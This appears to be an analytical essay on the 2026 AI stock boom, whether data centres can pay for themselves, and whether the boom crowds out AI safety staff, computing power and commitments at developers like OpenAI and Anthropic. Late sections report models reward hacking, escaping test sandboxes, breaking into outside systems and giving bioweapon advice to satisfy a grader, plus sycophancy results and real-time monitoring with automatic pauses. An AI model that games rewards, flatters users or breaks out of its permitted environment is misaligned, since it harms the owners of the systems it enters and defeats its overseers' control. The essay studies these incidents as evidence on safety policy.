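The prices are usually in logarithms. When β is zero, a high price doesn't make the next rise larger. When β is above zero, the rises tend to grow as the price climbs, and economists call the series explosive. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) ran a version of this test, adjusted for periods of unusually large price swings, on 12 companies with a stake in AI. They found widespread explosive episodes, but at different times. Nvidia's lasted from January to August 2024, while Alphabet and TSMC showed especially strong signs in the current cycle.

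But explosive prices can be rational. As people adopt a new technology, profits grow unusually fast for a while, and investors who foresee this will bid prices up at an accelerating rate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets with a new technology and no bubble. A widely used test wrongly detected a bubble in 93 to 100 per cent of the simulations, although its error rate should have been 5 per cent.

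Chen and colleagues then estimated how much of the real rise in share prices came from productivity, patents and spending on information technology, and tested whether the rest grew explosively, a sign of a bubble. It did from December 1999 to March 2000, during the dot-com boom, but not during the AI boom from 2020 to 2025, although Tesla and Apple individually showed signs of a bubble.

This is the best statistical evidence against an AI bubble. An important weakness is that a bubble can itself increase technology spending and patents, and the method would then treat part of the bubble as justified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have ruled out speculation. Their data also end before 2026, so they don't cover that year's share prices.

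Wang and Chen propose comparing prices with estimates of what companies are worth, testing for explosive growth, measuring hype and share sales, and checking whether the investment can pay for itself. They don't run these tests, but conclude from existing evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", mainly among highly valued private developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They see more support for the prices of leading chip companies because those companies had large revenues. Their main example was Nvidia, which lost almost half its value a few months later.

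That fall doesn't prove them wrong. As Fama pointed out, an economist needs a model of what a price should have been to call it too high, and any gap between the two could mean that the model is wrong. This applies to every test here, so economists can reasonably say that nobody can yet conclude that AI share prices are wrong.

### Whether the equipment can pay for itself

To find out whether companies have overbuilt, we need to know what the data centres will earn. Wang and Chen give a simple condition for a sound investment:

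annual AI revenue ≥ cost of assets / useful life + running costs + cost of capital × money invested

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion of computing equipment. Suppose the buildings and power supply last 20 years, running costs are $0.2 billion a year and investors want a return of 8 per cent. The revenue the campus needs then depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful:

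| Useful life of the equipment | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.9 billion |
| 4 years | $2.4 billion |
| 3 years | $2.9 billion |

A company could therefore forecast customer demand perfectly and still overbuild, if better chips made its equipment obsolete sooner than it expected.

There is good evidence of demand so far. Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of early 2026 was $81.6 billion, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. *Data Centers*, by Markus' Academy, summarises the optimistic case from a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh. Vacancy rates are at record lows, rents are growing at record rates, and developers build data centres only when they know who will occupy them. The main tenants also make large profits from advertising, online shopping and ordinary software, so they could survive heavy losses on AI, whereas many telecoms companies in the 1990s had no such profits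 from other businesses.

Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence than it looks, because its sales are largely other companies' capital expenditure and so show only that companies are building. Customers may also order more chips than they need during a shortage. Full data centres are better evidence, but a hyperscaler may have rented the space because of its own forecast. Revenue from customers outside the industry matters most. On this measure Anthropic's results are encouraging, since it spent less than half of its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, but one developer's success doesn't show that the whole industry's investment will be profitable.

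### Share prices and spending plans

By early December 2026, AI stocks had lost much of their value, but investment had not fallen. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were still rapidly increasing capital expenditure in the third quarter, and there was no sign that they had cut their plans for the year.

It may be too early to see a cut. The third quarter ended before the sell-off began, and companies often give full plans for the next year only with their annual results, in January and February. In the dot-com bust, American companies' investment in computers and telecoms equipment kept growing for months after the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000.

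The sell-off could reduce investment by making outside money more expensive. Realtid reports that investors already demand a higher return on hyperscalers' bonds than on those of other companies with the same credit rating. Suppose outside finance had stopped completely in the third quarter of 2026, just as capital expenditure caught up with operating cash flow. If that cash flow kept growing by 23 per cent a year, the five companies could still increase their spending at the same rate over the next year, instead of by 70 per cent.

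Investment would then keep growing, but more slowly, and the effect on suppliers could still be severe. A chipmaker whose shareholders expected 70 per cent growth would sell 28 per cent less than they expected. That could justify a large fall in its share price even while construction continued to grow.

The outlook is worse for companies that depend more on outside money. Epoch AI found that Oracle's capital expenditure already exceeded its operating cash flow. OpenAI still runs at a loss, and a venture like Hyperion has almost no money of its own. If these companies could no longer borrow or sell shares, they would have to cut spending or find a richer partner. A reversal would probably begin with them and could spread to the hyperscalers that rent them computing power.

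## What it would mean for a boom to crowd out safety work

Whether or not AI companies eventually cut their investment, the boom may already have changed how much safety work gets done. When people say that it has crowded out this work, they can mean three different things:

- **Absolute crowding out:** safety work has fewer resources than it had before the boom.
- **Relative crowding out:** safety work has a smaller share of all the resources that go into AI.
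- **Counterfactual crowding out:** safety work has fewer resources than it would have had without the boom.

Only counterfactual crowding out is a claim about what the boom caused. A safety budget can shrink during a boom because a donor lost interest for unrelated reasons, and its share of the field's spending can shrink just because the rest of the field grew.

### One example, three answers

Suppose safety funders spend $150 million a year on 500 researchers, out of 10,000 people who work on AI. A boom then raises pay, the safety budget and the size of the field. Without the boom, pay would have stayed the same and the safety budget would have grown slowly.

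| | Before the boom | Later, with the boom | Later, without the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | $150m | $300m | $180m |
| Pay per researcher | $300,000 | $420,000 | $300,000 |
| Safety researchers | 500 | 714 | 600 |
| All AI researchers | 10,000 | 20,000 | not needed |
| Safety share | 5% | 3.6% | not needed |

Safety work is crowded out here in relative but not absolute terms, because its share fell from 5 to 3.6 per cent even though it gained 214 researchers. The boom did not cause a loss, since it left safety work with 114 more researchers than it would otherwise have had.

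The answers depend on the size of the safety budget. At the higher pay, funders need $210 million to keep 500 researchers, $252 million to employ the 600 there would have been without the boom, and $420 million to keep a 5 per cent share. With $230 million they could employ 548. Safety teams would be growing, but the field would have 52 fewer researchers than it would have had without the boom.

The weak point in any such calculation is the column for a world without the boom. If funders would have spent more than $214 million at pre-boom pay, the boom in the example reduced safety work after all. Estimating what they would have spent means guessing how much of their money, and how much of their concern about AI, came from the boom.

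### When researchers are scarce

In the example, $60 million of the extra $150 million goes to raises for the original 500 posts. Romer (2001) explains why in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. Spending on researchers is their number multiplied by their average pay, so if their number can't grow, extra spending can only raise their pay.

The best-known evidence comes from Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, which found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields related to defence. Between 1980 and 1984, this spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that the rise increased physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. A laboratory whose payroll budget rose by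 11 per cent while pay rose by 6.2 per cent could hire only 4.5 per cent more people. A commentary on the study, *rerouting the pork barrel*, adds that mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get similar raises, which makes it more likely that the defence money caused the increase.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. He also argued that federal funding crowded out private research because even companies that received none of it had to pay their scientists more. Safety funders could be in the same position as those companies, since they compete for people whose pay depends on what AI developers can offer.

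Pay is a smaller obstacle if safety researchers care enough about the work to accept less. If they accepted $350,000 in the example, $300 million would employ 857 of them instead of 714.

The supply of researchers also grows eventually. From 1986 to 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded each year rose from about 12,500 to 19,000. Noncitizens accounted for most of the growth, and Romer blames American universities for the weak response among citizens. In the worked example, the field doubles in size when pay rises by 40 per cent, which is a strong response. That may be realistic for new graduates, but the supply of researchers with ten years' experience can't grow quickly. Crowding out through pay should therefore be worst early in a boom and for the most senior posts.

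### Why fashionable fields attract too many people

Researchers might leave safety work for reasons other than higher pay. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) argue in *On the Direction of Innovation* that a market with a fixed number of researchers puts too many of them into the most rewarding fields, even when the rewards match the benefit to society.

Suppose two researchers can each work on a fashionable problem worth $200 million or a neglected one worth $100 million. A researcher working alone has a 40 per cent chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 50 per cent chance.

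| | Total expected value | What each researcher expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the fashionable problem | $100m | $50m each |
| They split up | $120m | $80m and $40m |

It is better for society if the two researchers work on different problems, but the one on the neglected problem can raise her expected reward from $40 million to $50 million by switching to the fashionable one. Her move adds only $20 million to the expected value of the fashionable problem. The other $30 million of her reward would otherwise have gone to her colleague.

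In a larger version of the model, the best allocation of researchers produces up to about 20 per cent more value than the market does. The loss can be much greater when researchers move on to new problems after solving old ones, because they rush to solve the best problems and give too little weight to the problems left for later. The result depends on each extra researcher on a problem adding less to the chance of solving it. If two people on the same problem were twice as likely to solve it as one, the first version of the mistake would disappear.

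Safety work probably suffers more than the neglected problem in the example, because much of its benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) identifies this kind of distortion, in which firms choose projects that let them keep more of the benefit. It also finds that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects.

These models explain why safety work might have too few researchers even in years without a boom. A boom worsens the shortage only if it raises the rewards of other AI research more than those of safety research. Safety research can also become fashionable, and too many people may then work on its most popular topics.

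*Research Bubbles* (Gersbach and Komarov, 2020) adds a role for mistaken forecasts. In its model, people choose a field partly because they are optimistic about its effect on the economy, so a government that asks researchers how important their field is will get an overoptimistic answer. The same selection could bias safety researchers' forecasts of danger, since people who expect AI to be harmless are unlikely to become safety researchers.

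### Computing power, money and managers' time

Safety teams run experiments on chips that a developer could otherwise use to train its next model or serve customers. In Amodei's simplified example, each dollar of computing that served customers brought in $3. During a shortage, each dollar of computing that a safety team used could therefore cost the company up to $3 in sales. When data centres are partly idle, the same experiments cost almost nothing extra, so a glut of chips after a bust could leave safety teams with more computing power if their employer survives.

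Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make AI safer, though. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who compete to build a powerful system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone:

- performance = *B* × (computing for performance)^β
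- safety = *A* × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how much extra computing improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance improves. A high θ means a high "safety tax", the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one.

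If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, it multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at nine to one, a 10 per cent risk of disaster.

| θ | Risk of disaster after doubling all computing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 13.6% |

When θ is 2, the developer has twice as much compute for safety as before, but its system is more dangerous. Anyone who measured only safety resources would wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

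When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues checked this numerically for many values but did not prove it. Nobody knows θ for real AI systems, but it could be low or even negative for products that customers won't buy unless they are safe, such as self-driving cars.

In the model, forecasts could also affect safety without diverting staff or chips. Doubling both the value of winning and the harm from a disaster has the same effect on developers' choices as halving the price of computing. If θ is high, a forecast that makes winning look more valuable could therefore lead developers to take more risk.

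In the model, investors can make AI safer by funding a careful developer if its advantage becomes so large that rivals can no longer compete, because it can then concentrate on safety. But a modest advantage for a developer that is only somewhat more careful often increases the risk of disaster, partly because its rivals cut corners to keep up.

A boom can either reduce or increase funding for safety work. High expected returns on AI shares give a donor a reason to keep her money invested, but rising share prices also make her richer. A donor with $1 billion who gives 3 per cent of it to safety work each year gives $30 million. If the boom doubles her wealth and she cuts her giving to 2 per cent, she gives $40 million.

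Managers' time is the hardest resource to expand, because a company can hire more researchers but has only one chief executive. Each new product, large contract and rival's launch takes hours that she could have spent on safety decisions, and more frequent launches create more of those decisions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that fierce competition gives developers a reason to devote most of their human and AI labour to improving models and holding off rivals. The argument is based on incentives, and outsiders would struggle to test it because companies don't publish how their managers spend their time.

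### Safety work that also improves the product

Measuring crowding out requires deciding which work counts as safety work, which is difficult because much of it also makes AI more useful. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can separate the two. It combined 12 ordinary tests into one score for general ability, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the general score and a safety test ranked the models in the same order.

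| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
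| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The ordinary tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the three safety tests at the top of the table tracked general ability at least as closely as ordinary tests tracked each other. A company could raise its scores on those three by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse as models became more capable.

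These numbers describe models from 2024 and earlier, and may be different for newer ones. A high correlation means that a rising safety score is poor evidence that anyone did extra safety work. It doesn't show that a particular project is useless for safety, because a project can make a model both more capable and less dangerous.

Companies may also relabel work when they have something to gain. Each year, American tax authorities reject 20 to 30 per cent of the spending that firms claim as research, according to figures Romer cites. Nobody audits claims about safety spending in the same way.

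In the worked example, whether the boom crowds out safety work can depend on what counts as safety work. Suppose a narrower count excludes anything a company would do anyway to sell its product, such as making a chatbot follow instructions. If this removes 100 of the 500 researchers before the boom, 300 of the 714 with the boom and 120 of the 600 without it, the narrow counts are 400, 414 and 480. The boom then leaves 66 fewer safety researchers than there would have been without it, rather than the 114 more found with the broader count.

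Published definitions don't settle which count is right. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include many harms well short of catastrophe. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also counts work that makes models more reliable. It used OpenAI's o3-mini to sort papers into eight categories by title and abstract, so the result depends on how researchers describe their own work.

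People sometimes disagree about whether a project helps safety at all. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harm caused by AI that does its task badly from harm caused by AI that is very good at the wrong task. Someone worried about medical errors would welcome research that makes models more competent, but that added competence might be why someone worried that AI could seize power objects to the research.

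The overlap with products is also the best reason to expect crowding in. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path to superintelligence, points out that developers can't make good use of systems that are unsafe or hard to control. The more a developer wants to sell or use such systems, the more it should spend on fixing those problems. This incentive helps some kinds of safety work much more than others. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to add and barely reduces the model's abilities. Commercial demand will do little to support techniques that make a product slower or less capable, or that delay its release.

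### Safety work that needs the newest models

Some safety work can't exist without the boom, because researchers can't test a model for dangerous abilities until someone has built it. Everyone testing that model therefore counts as a gain compared with a world without the boom. But more safety staff doesn't necessarily mean more safety, just as a town that opens a chemical plant and hires ten inspectors isn't necessarily safer than before.

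Faster progress also leaves less time to study each model. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models, and so learn less before AI reaches any given level of ability. In the worked example, 600 researchers who had a year with each generation could do 600 researcher-years of work on it. If the boom cut that to six months, 714 researchers could do only 357 researcher-years, and it would take 1,200 researchers to match the original 600 researcher-years.

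This probably overstates the loss, because much of what researchers learn from one model applies to the next, and better models can help with the research. But the boom could still reduce the amount of safety work finished before a dangerous model arrives, even if it adds safety researchers.

The paper also argues that testing a model for danger helps only if the developer can delay or withhold it when the test goes badly. If competition makes delay too difficult, the same number of evaluators with the same budget will prevent less harm.

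### Whether a falling share matters

A share of AI spending is an odd target for safety work, because the right amount depends on how much danger there is and how far money can reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this reasoning to estimate what society should spend to avoid human extinction. In his simplest formula, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should be:

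effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

He cautiously assumes that 1 per cent more spending reduces the risk by 0.01 per cent, that the risk is 1 per cent, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent, which is more than $500 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion.

His full model suggests spending even more, 15.8 per cent of national income a year for a decade, without counting future generations. The result is very sensitive to its assumptions. Across 10 million simulations with different parameter values, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

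Total spending on AI doesn't appear in the formula. If the field doubles and the risk stays the same, safety work can fall from 5 to 3.6 per cent of researchers without becoming less adequate. A falling share matters if the risk grows along with the field. In the full model, doubling the risk from 1 to 2 per cent raises the best level of safety spending by about half, from 15.8 to 23.2 per cent of income, so safety spending still wouldn't need to double when the field did.

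Gilson (2026), in an article on this research for Stanford's business school, writes that reducing the risks requires diverting money from the AI race. But money alone may not achieve much quickly. Jones assumes that spending reduces risk at a steady rate, but if a field of a few hundred or a few thousand people received $500 billion in a year, most of it would go to higher pay. If researchers are the bottleneck, funders might do better to train more of them, as Romer recommended for science in general.

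Jones also asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI uses and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would make computing more expensive. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, more expensive computing makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If θ is lower, the tax would lead them to build less safe systems, and the research it funded would have to offset that harm before it improved safety overall.

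## Safety work inside AI companies

A few AI developers control most of the chips that train the newest models, and their own staff usually see those models first. If the boom is crowding out safety work, the effect should appear in how these companies divide their people, money and computing power, but they publish very little about that.

### What the companies have counted

The best figures come from Anthropic, which measured its own use of computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work used 6 per cent of the computing power the company devoted to AI research and development. Anthropic counted alignment (getting models to act as people intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and evaluation as safety work. Safety projects received 12 per cent of the computing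 power that AI agents directed in research.

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed computing as capability work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. Computing power is also a poor measure of effort, since a safety researcher may need far fewer chips than a colleague who trains large models. But the 6 per cent is a share of computing that excludes what is used to serve customers. If serving customers took half of the total, as in Amodei's simplified example, safety work used about 3 per cent of all computing.

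One week of data can't show a trend, but we can work out how far safety teams' share of research computing would have had to fall for them to have lost computing power. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later it spent $8.95 billion, 3.8 times as much. If research took the same fraction of spending in both years, safety teams would have lost computing power only if their share a year earlier was above 23 per cent (3.8 times 6 per cent). That would be surprisingly high, so absolute crowding out of computing power is unlikely at Anthropic. Relative crowding out is quite possible, because the share could have fallen from 10 per cent, for example, without outsiders knowing.

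Staff figures are vaguer. Arab 48's *"أنثروبيك" توظّف خبراء لمنع "كلود" من تقديم إرشادات لصنع الأسلحة* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said in July that hundreds of Anthropic's employees were evaluating risks and fixing weaknesses. That could be anything from 200 to 900 people, or 4 to 17 per cent of about 5,300 employees. The spokesperson was discussing how the company stops Claude from helping people make weapons, so many of those employees may be protecting the product rather than doing research.

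The same article reports salaries of $200,000 to $250,000 for new specialists in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. Anthropic can hire a biologist or an explosives expert without outbidding other developers for an AI researcher, so competition for AI researchers should limit this kind of safety work less than other kinds.

Anthropic doesn't disclose what it spends on safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company's draft prospectus gave no figure but warned that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. Crowding out would happen through this competition, and Anthropic is in a good position to know about it. But outsiders can't tell whether safety research has lost resources without knowing how much it receives.

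Other large developers do not appear to have published comparable shares for 2026. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent so far in 2024. This is evidence that safety work there was not being crowded out in absolute terms at the time, but the researchers did not compare their team's growth with that of the rest of the company.

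Anthropic would like its competitors to publish similar measurements. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for making them. Companies may therefore count different work as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company's embedded evaluators will monitor its figures. The evaluators could at least check that Anthropic counts the same things each time.

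### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded because the 20 per cent was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI also never explained whether it meant 20 per cent every year or in total over the four years. The table uses the more generous reading, 20 per cent every year, and an assumed yearly tripling of the company's computing power, the pace Amodei has estimated for the industry.

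| Year of the pledge | Total computing power | Superalignment's allocation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while the team's share almost disappeared.

By most accounts, OpenAI didn't keep the promise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About half a dozen people familiar with the team told journalists that it never got close to the promised 20 per cent, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other research groups. In October 2024 it disbanded a smaller team that studied how prepared the world was for very capable AI, and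 in February 2026 it disbanded another that worked on the company's mission.

If those accounts are right, OpenAI prioritized other uses of its chips over the team's work, which is relative crowding out. The accounts don't show how many chips the team would have had without the boom, since a smaller OpenAI would have had fewer chips and might never have made the pledge. Internal politics may also have mattered, since Sutskever had supported the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and played little part in the company afterwards.

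OpenAI is also the best example of a company whose safety staff shrank in absolute terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of very powerful future AI and that only about 16 were left. He thought that people had given up one by one as the company concentrated on products. This is one critic's estimate for a narrow group, and some who left continued safety work elsewhere, including Leike, who went on to lead similar work at Anthropic.

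### Anthropic's promise to pause

Competition made Anthropic less willing to pause training. Its 2023 policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The news aggregator Particle News reports that Anthropic replaced this requirement with a non-binding safety roadmap in February 2026.

The company's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said at the time that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors continued. The new policy also said that if careful developers paused, they would lose their ability to do safety research and the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument may be right, but it could justify almost any speed, because a developer never finds out what its competitors would have done if it had stopped.

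This is better evidence of a cause than most, because the company itself named competition as the reason. The change happened during a dispute with the American defence department over whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which Amodei refused to allow. Particle News connects the two, but a dispute about military use doesn't obviously explain a change to the rules for training.

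The change would not show up in counts of staff or chips, but it is relevant to counterfactual crowding out. If Anthropic had had fewer or poorer competitors, it would probably have kept the promise, and a bad test result would have been more likely to stop a model. The boom made those competitors richer, but Anthropic was reacting to how fast they were moving, which is different from believing an exaggerated forecast.

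In September Anthropic wrote that it would expect its measurements, including the one for computing power, to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. It did not say in which direction or by how much, but the remark implies that competition affects how it divides its computing power now.

Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. If he is right, researchers who care about safety have some bargaining power because researchers are scarce. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to build powerful AI itself. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Amodei's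 evidence is his own recruiting experience, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### When training outgrew the checks on it

Nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. In the year before the delay, it had several times taken people or computing power away from other work for safety or security.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the spring of 2026 the company was producing training tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could check them. Some tasks allowed reward hacking, meaning a model could earn the reward without doing the job. A person had to judge every task that the automatic checks flagged, and faulty tasks arrived faster than staff could fix them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10 per cent of them.

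To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks it knew were vulnerable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attack other systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. None of the company's ordinary models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic deliberately made the training bad, so the experiment shows that skipping the checks can be dangerous, but not how much harm the backlog did.

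This is the clearest known case of relative crowding out inside a developer. Anthropic was improving its checks, but the training those checks had to cover grew faster. The cause is also fairly clear, because every new task added to the work of a limited number of reviewers. Faster growth left these reviewers less able to do their job, even though it took nothing away from them.

### Pauses and staff moves

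OpenAI revealed in July that its models had escaped a sandbox during testing and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which Claude had entered real computer systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies paused some of their work but continued developing new models.

| 2026 | What the company did | Why, by its own account |
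|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to safeguards and security | Its exposure was growing faster than its defences |
| August | Anthropic paused some cyber evaluations, and paused riskier training tasks for several weeks | Claude had entered real systems during tests |
| August | OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement-learning run and expanded monitoring | It was studying signs of misalignment |
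| November | Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks and began moving over 100 more people to safety projects | It wanted to meet a higher standard |

The August pauses are good evidence that incidents can shift resources toward safety work. They came soon after the disclosures, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it needed time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. According to Fortune, OpenAI introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time.

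The cost of some of this safety work rises as companies use AI more. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A company that spends $1 billion running monitored models would pay another $200 million to monitor them, and twice as much if it ran them twice as often. The boom increases this spending, but mainly because it creates more activity to monitor.

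Anthropic began reassigning the 150 engineers in April, before the summer's incidents, though Axios mentions them together, which makes the move look like another response. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic says it reassigned them because it had just built Mythos, a model capable enough to attract well-resourced hackers, and was running more AI agents than its existing security could handle. It also paused work on most new product features, so for a few months safety and security work crowded out product development.

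The move was fairly small. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did about as much work as 38 permanent staff would do in a year. Some of that was not safety work by most definitions, since reliability includes keeping the service running for customers.

### Incidents or money?

On 30 November, after AI shares had been falling for weeks, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving over 100 more, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the decision. The announcement does not fit well with the idea that investment conditions decide how much developers do for safety, since we might then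 expect them to do more when money is plentiful and cut back when it becomes scarce.

Anthropic could easily afford the delay, however. It had completed the largest share sale on record 11 days earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The sale alone can't explain the delay, because the prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a postponement of more than a month. But the company had plenty of cash even before the sale, so the delay is weak evidence of what a developer short of cash would do.

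TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether the delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. The article accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

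Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. In August, Heath had thought OpenAI's pause would probably have caused a strong market reaction if the company had been listed. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Funds that track a global share index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the news.

These few cases suggest that investment affects how many resources a developer has, and that incidents and fear of incidents affect how it divides them. Anthropic could spare 150 engineers in April because it had hired thousands of people during the boom. OpenAI's experience in 2023 and 2024 suggests that growth alone doesn't give safety teams a larger share of resources. None of the cases involves a developer that suffered a serious incident after its money had run out, when it would have the strongest reason to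 spend more on safety but be least able to do so.

### Automated safety research

If AI agents can do safety research, the main shortage could become chips rather than people. A small safety team with plenty of chips could then still get a lot done.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine AI agents an open-ended problem in AI safety and left them to propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that after 800 hours of combined work the agents had closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between a simple method and the target. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in a week.

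The agents used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. Two researchers each paid $420,000 a year, as in the earlier worked example, would cost about $16,000 for the week. The agents achieved much more for a similar price, although this comparison excludes the time people spent preparing the experiment.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in an ordinary week. They also worked on one problem with a numerical score, so they could try many ideas and keep whatever raised it. Much safety research has no such score, including research on whether a model is hiding its intentions. Anthropic also sells these agents, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study.

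If results like these hold up, safety work would depend less on hiring scarce, highly paid researchers and more on the price of computing. A chip shortage would then hurt safety teams more, and any cheap chips left over from a bust would help them more.

Automation helps both safety and capability research, and safety work falls behind if capability research benefits more. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. Nobody has published a similar estimate for safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements that could reveal whether capability research is benefiting more, including how researchers divide their time.

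Anthropic's figures for July are slightly reassuring. Safety work accounted for 12 per cent of the computing power that agents directed, compared with 6 per cent of the computing power used for research overall. The 12 per cent may be a better guide to effort, because an agent's computing power partly replaces a researcher's time, while large training experiments probably dominate the overall total. However, the 12 per cent figure covers only one week at one company.

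Amodei also plans to give safety teams a head start. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, researchers may not use it to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work once the company has cleared it. If such a model arrived every four months, this restriction would apply about 12 per cent of the time. TechTrenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety.

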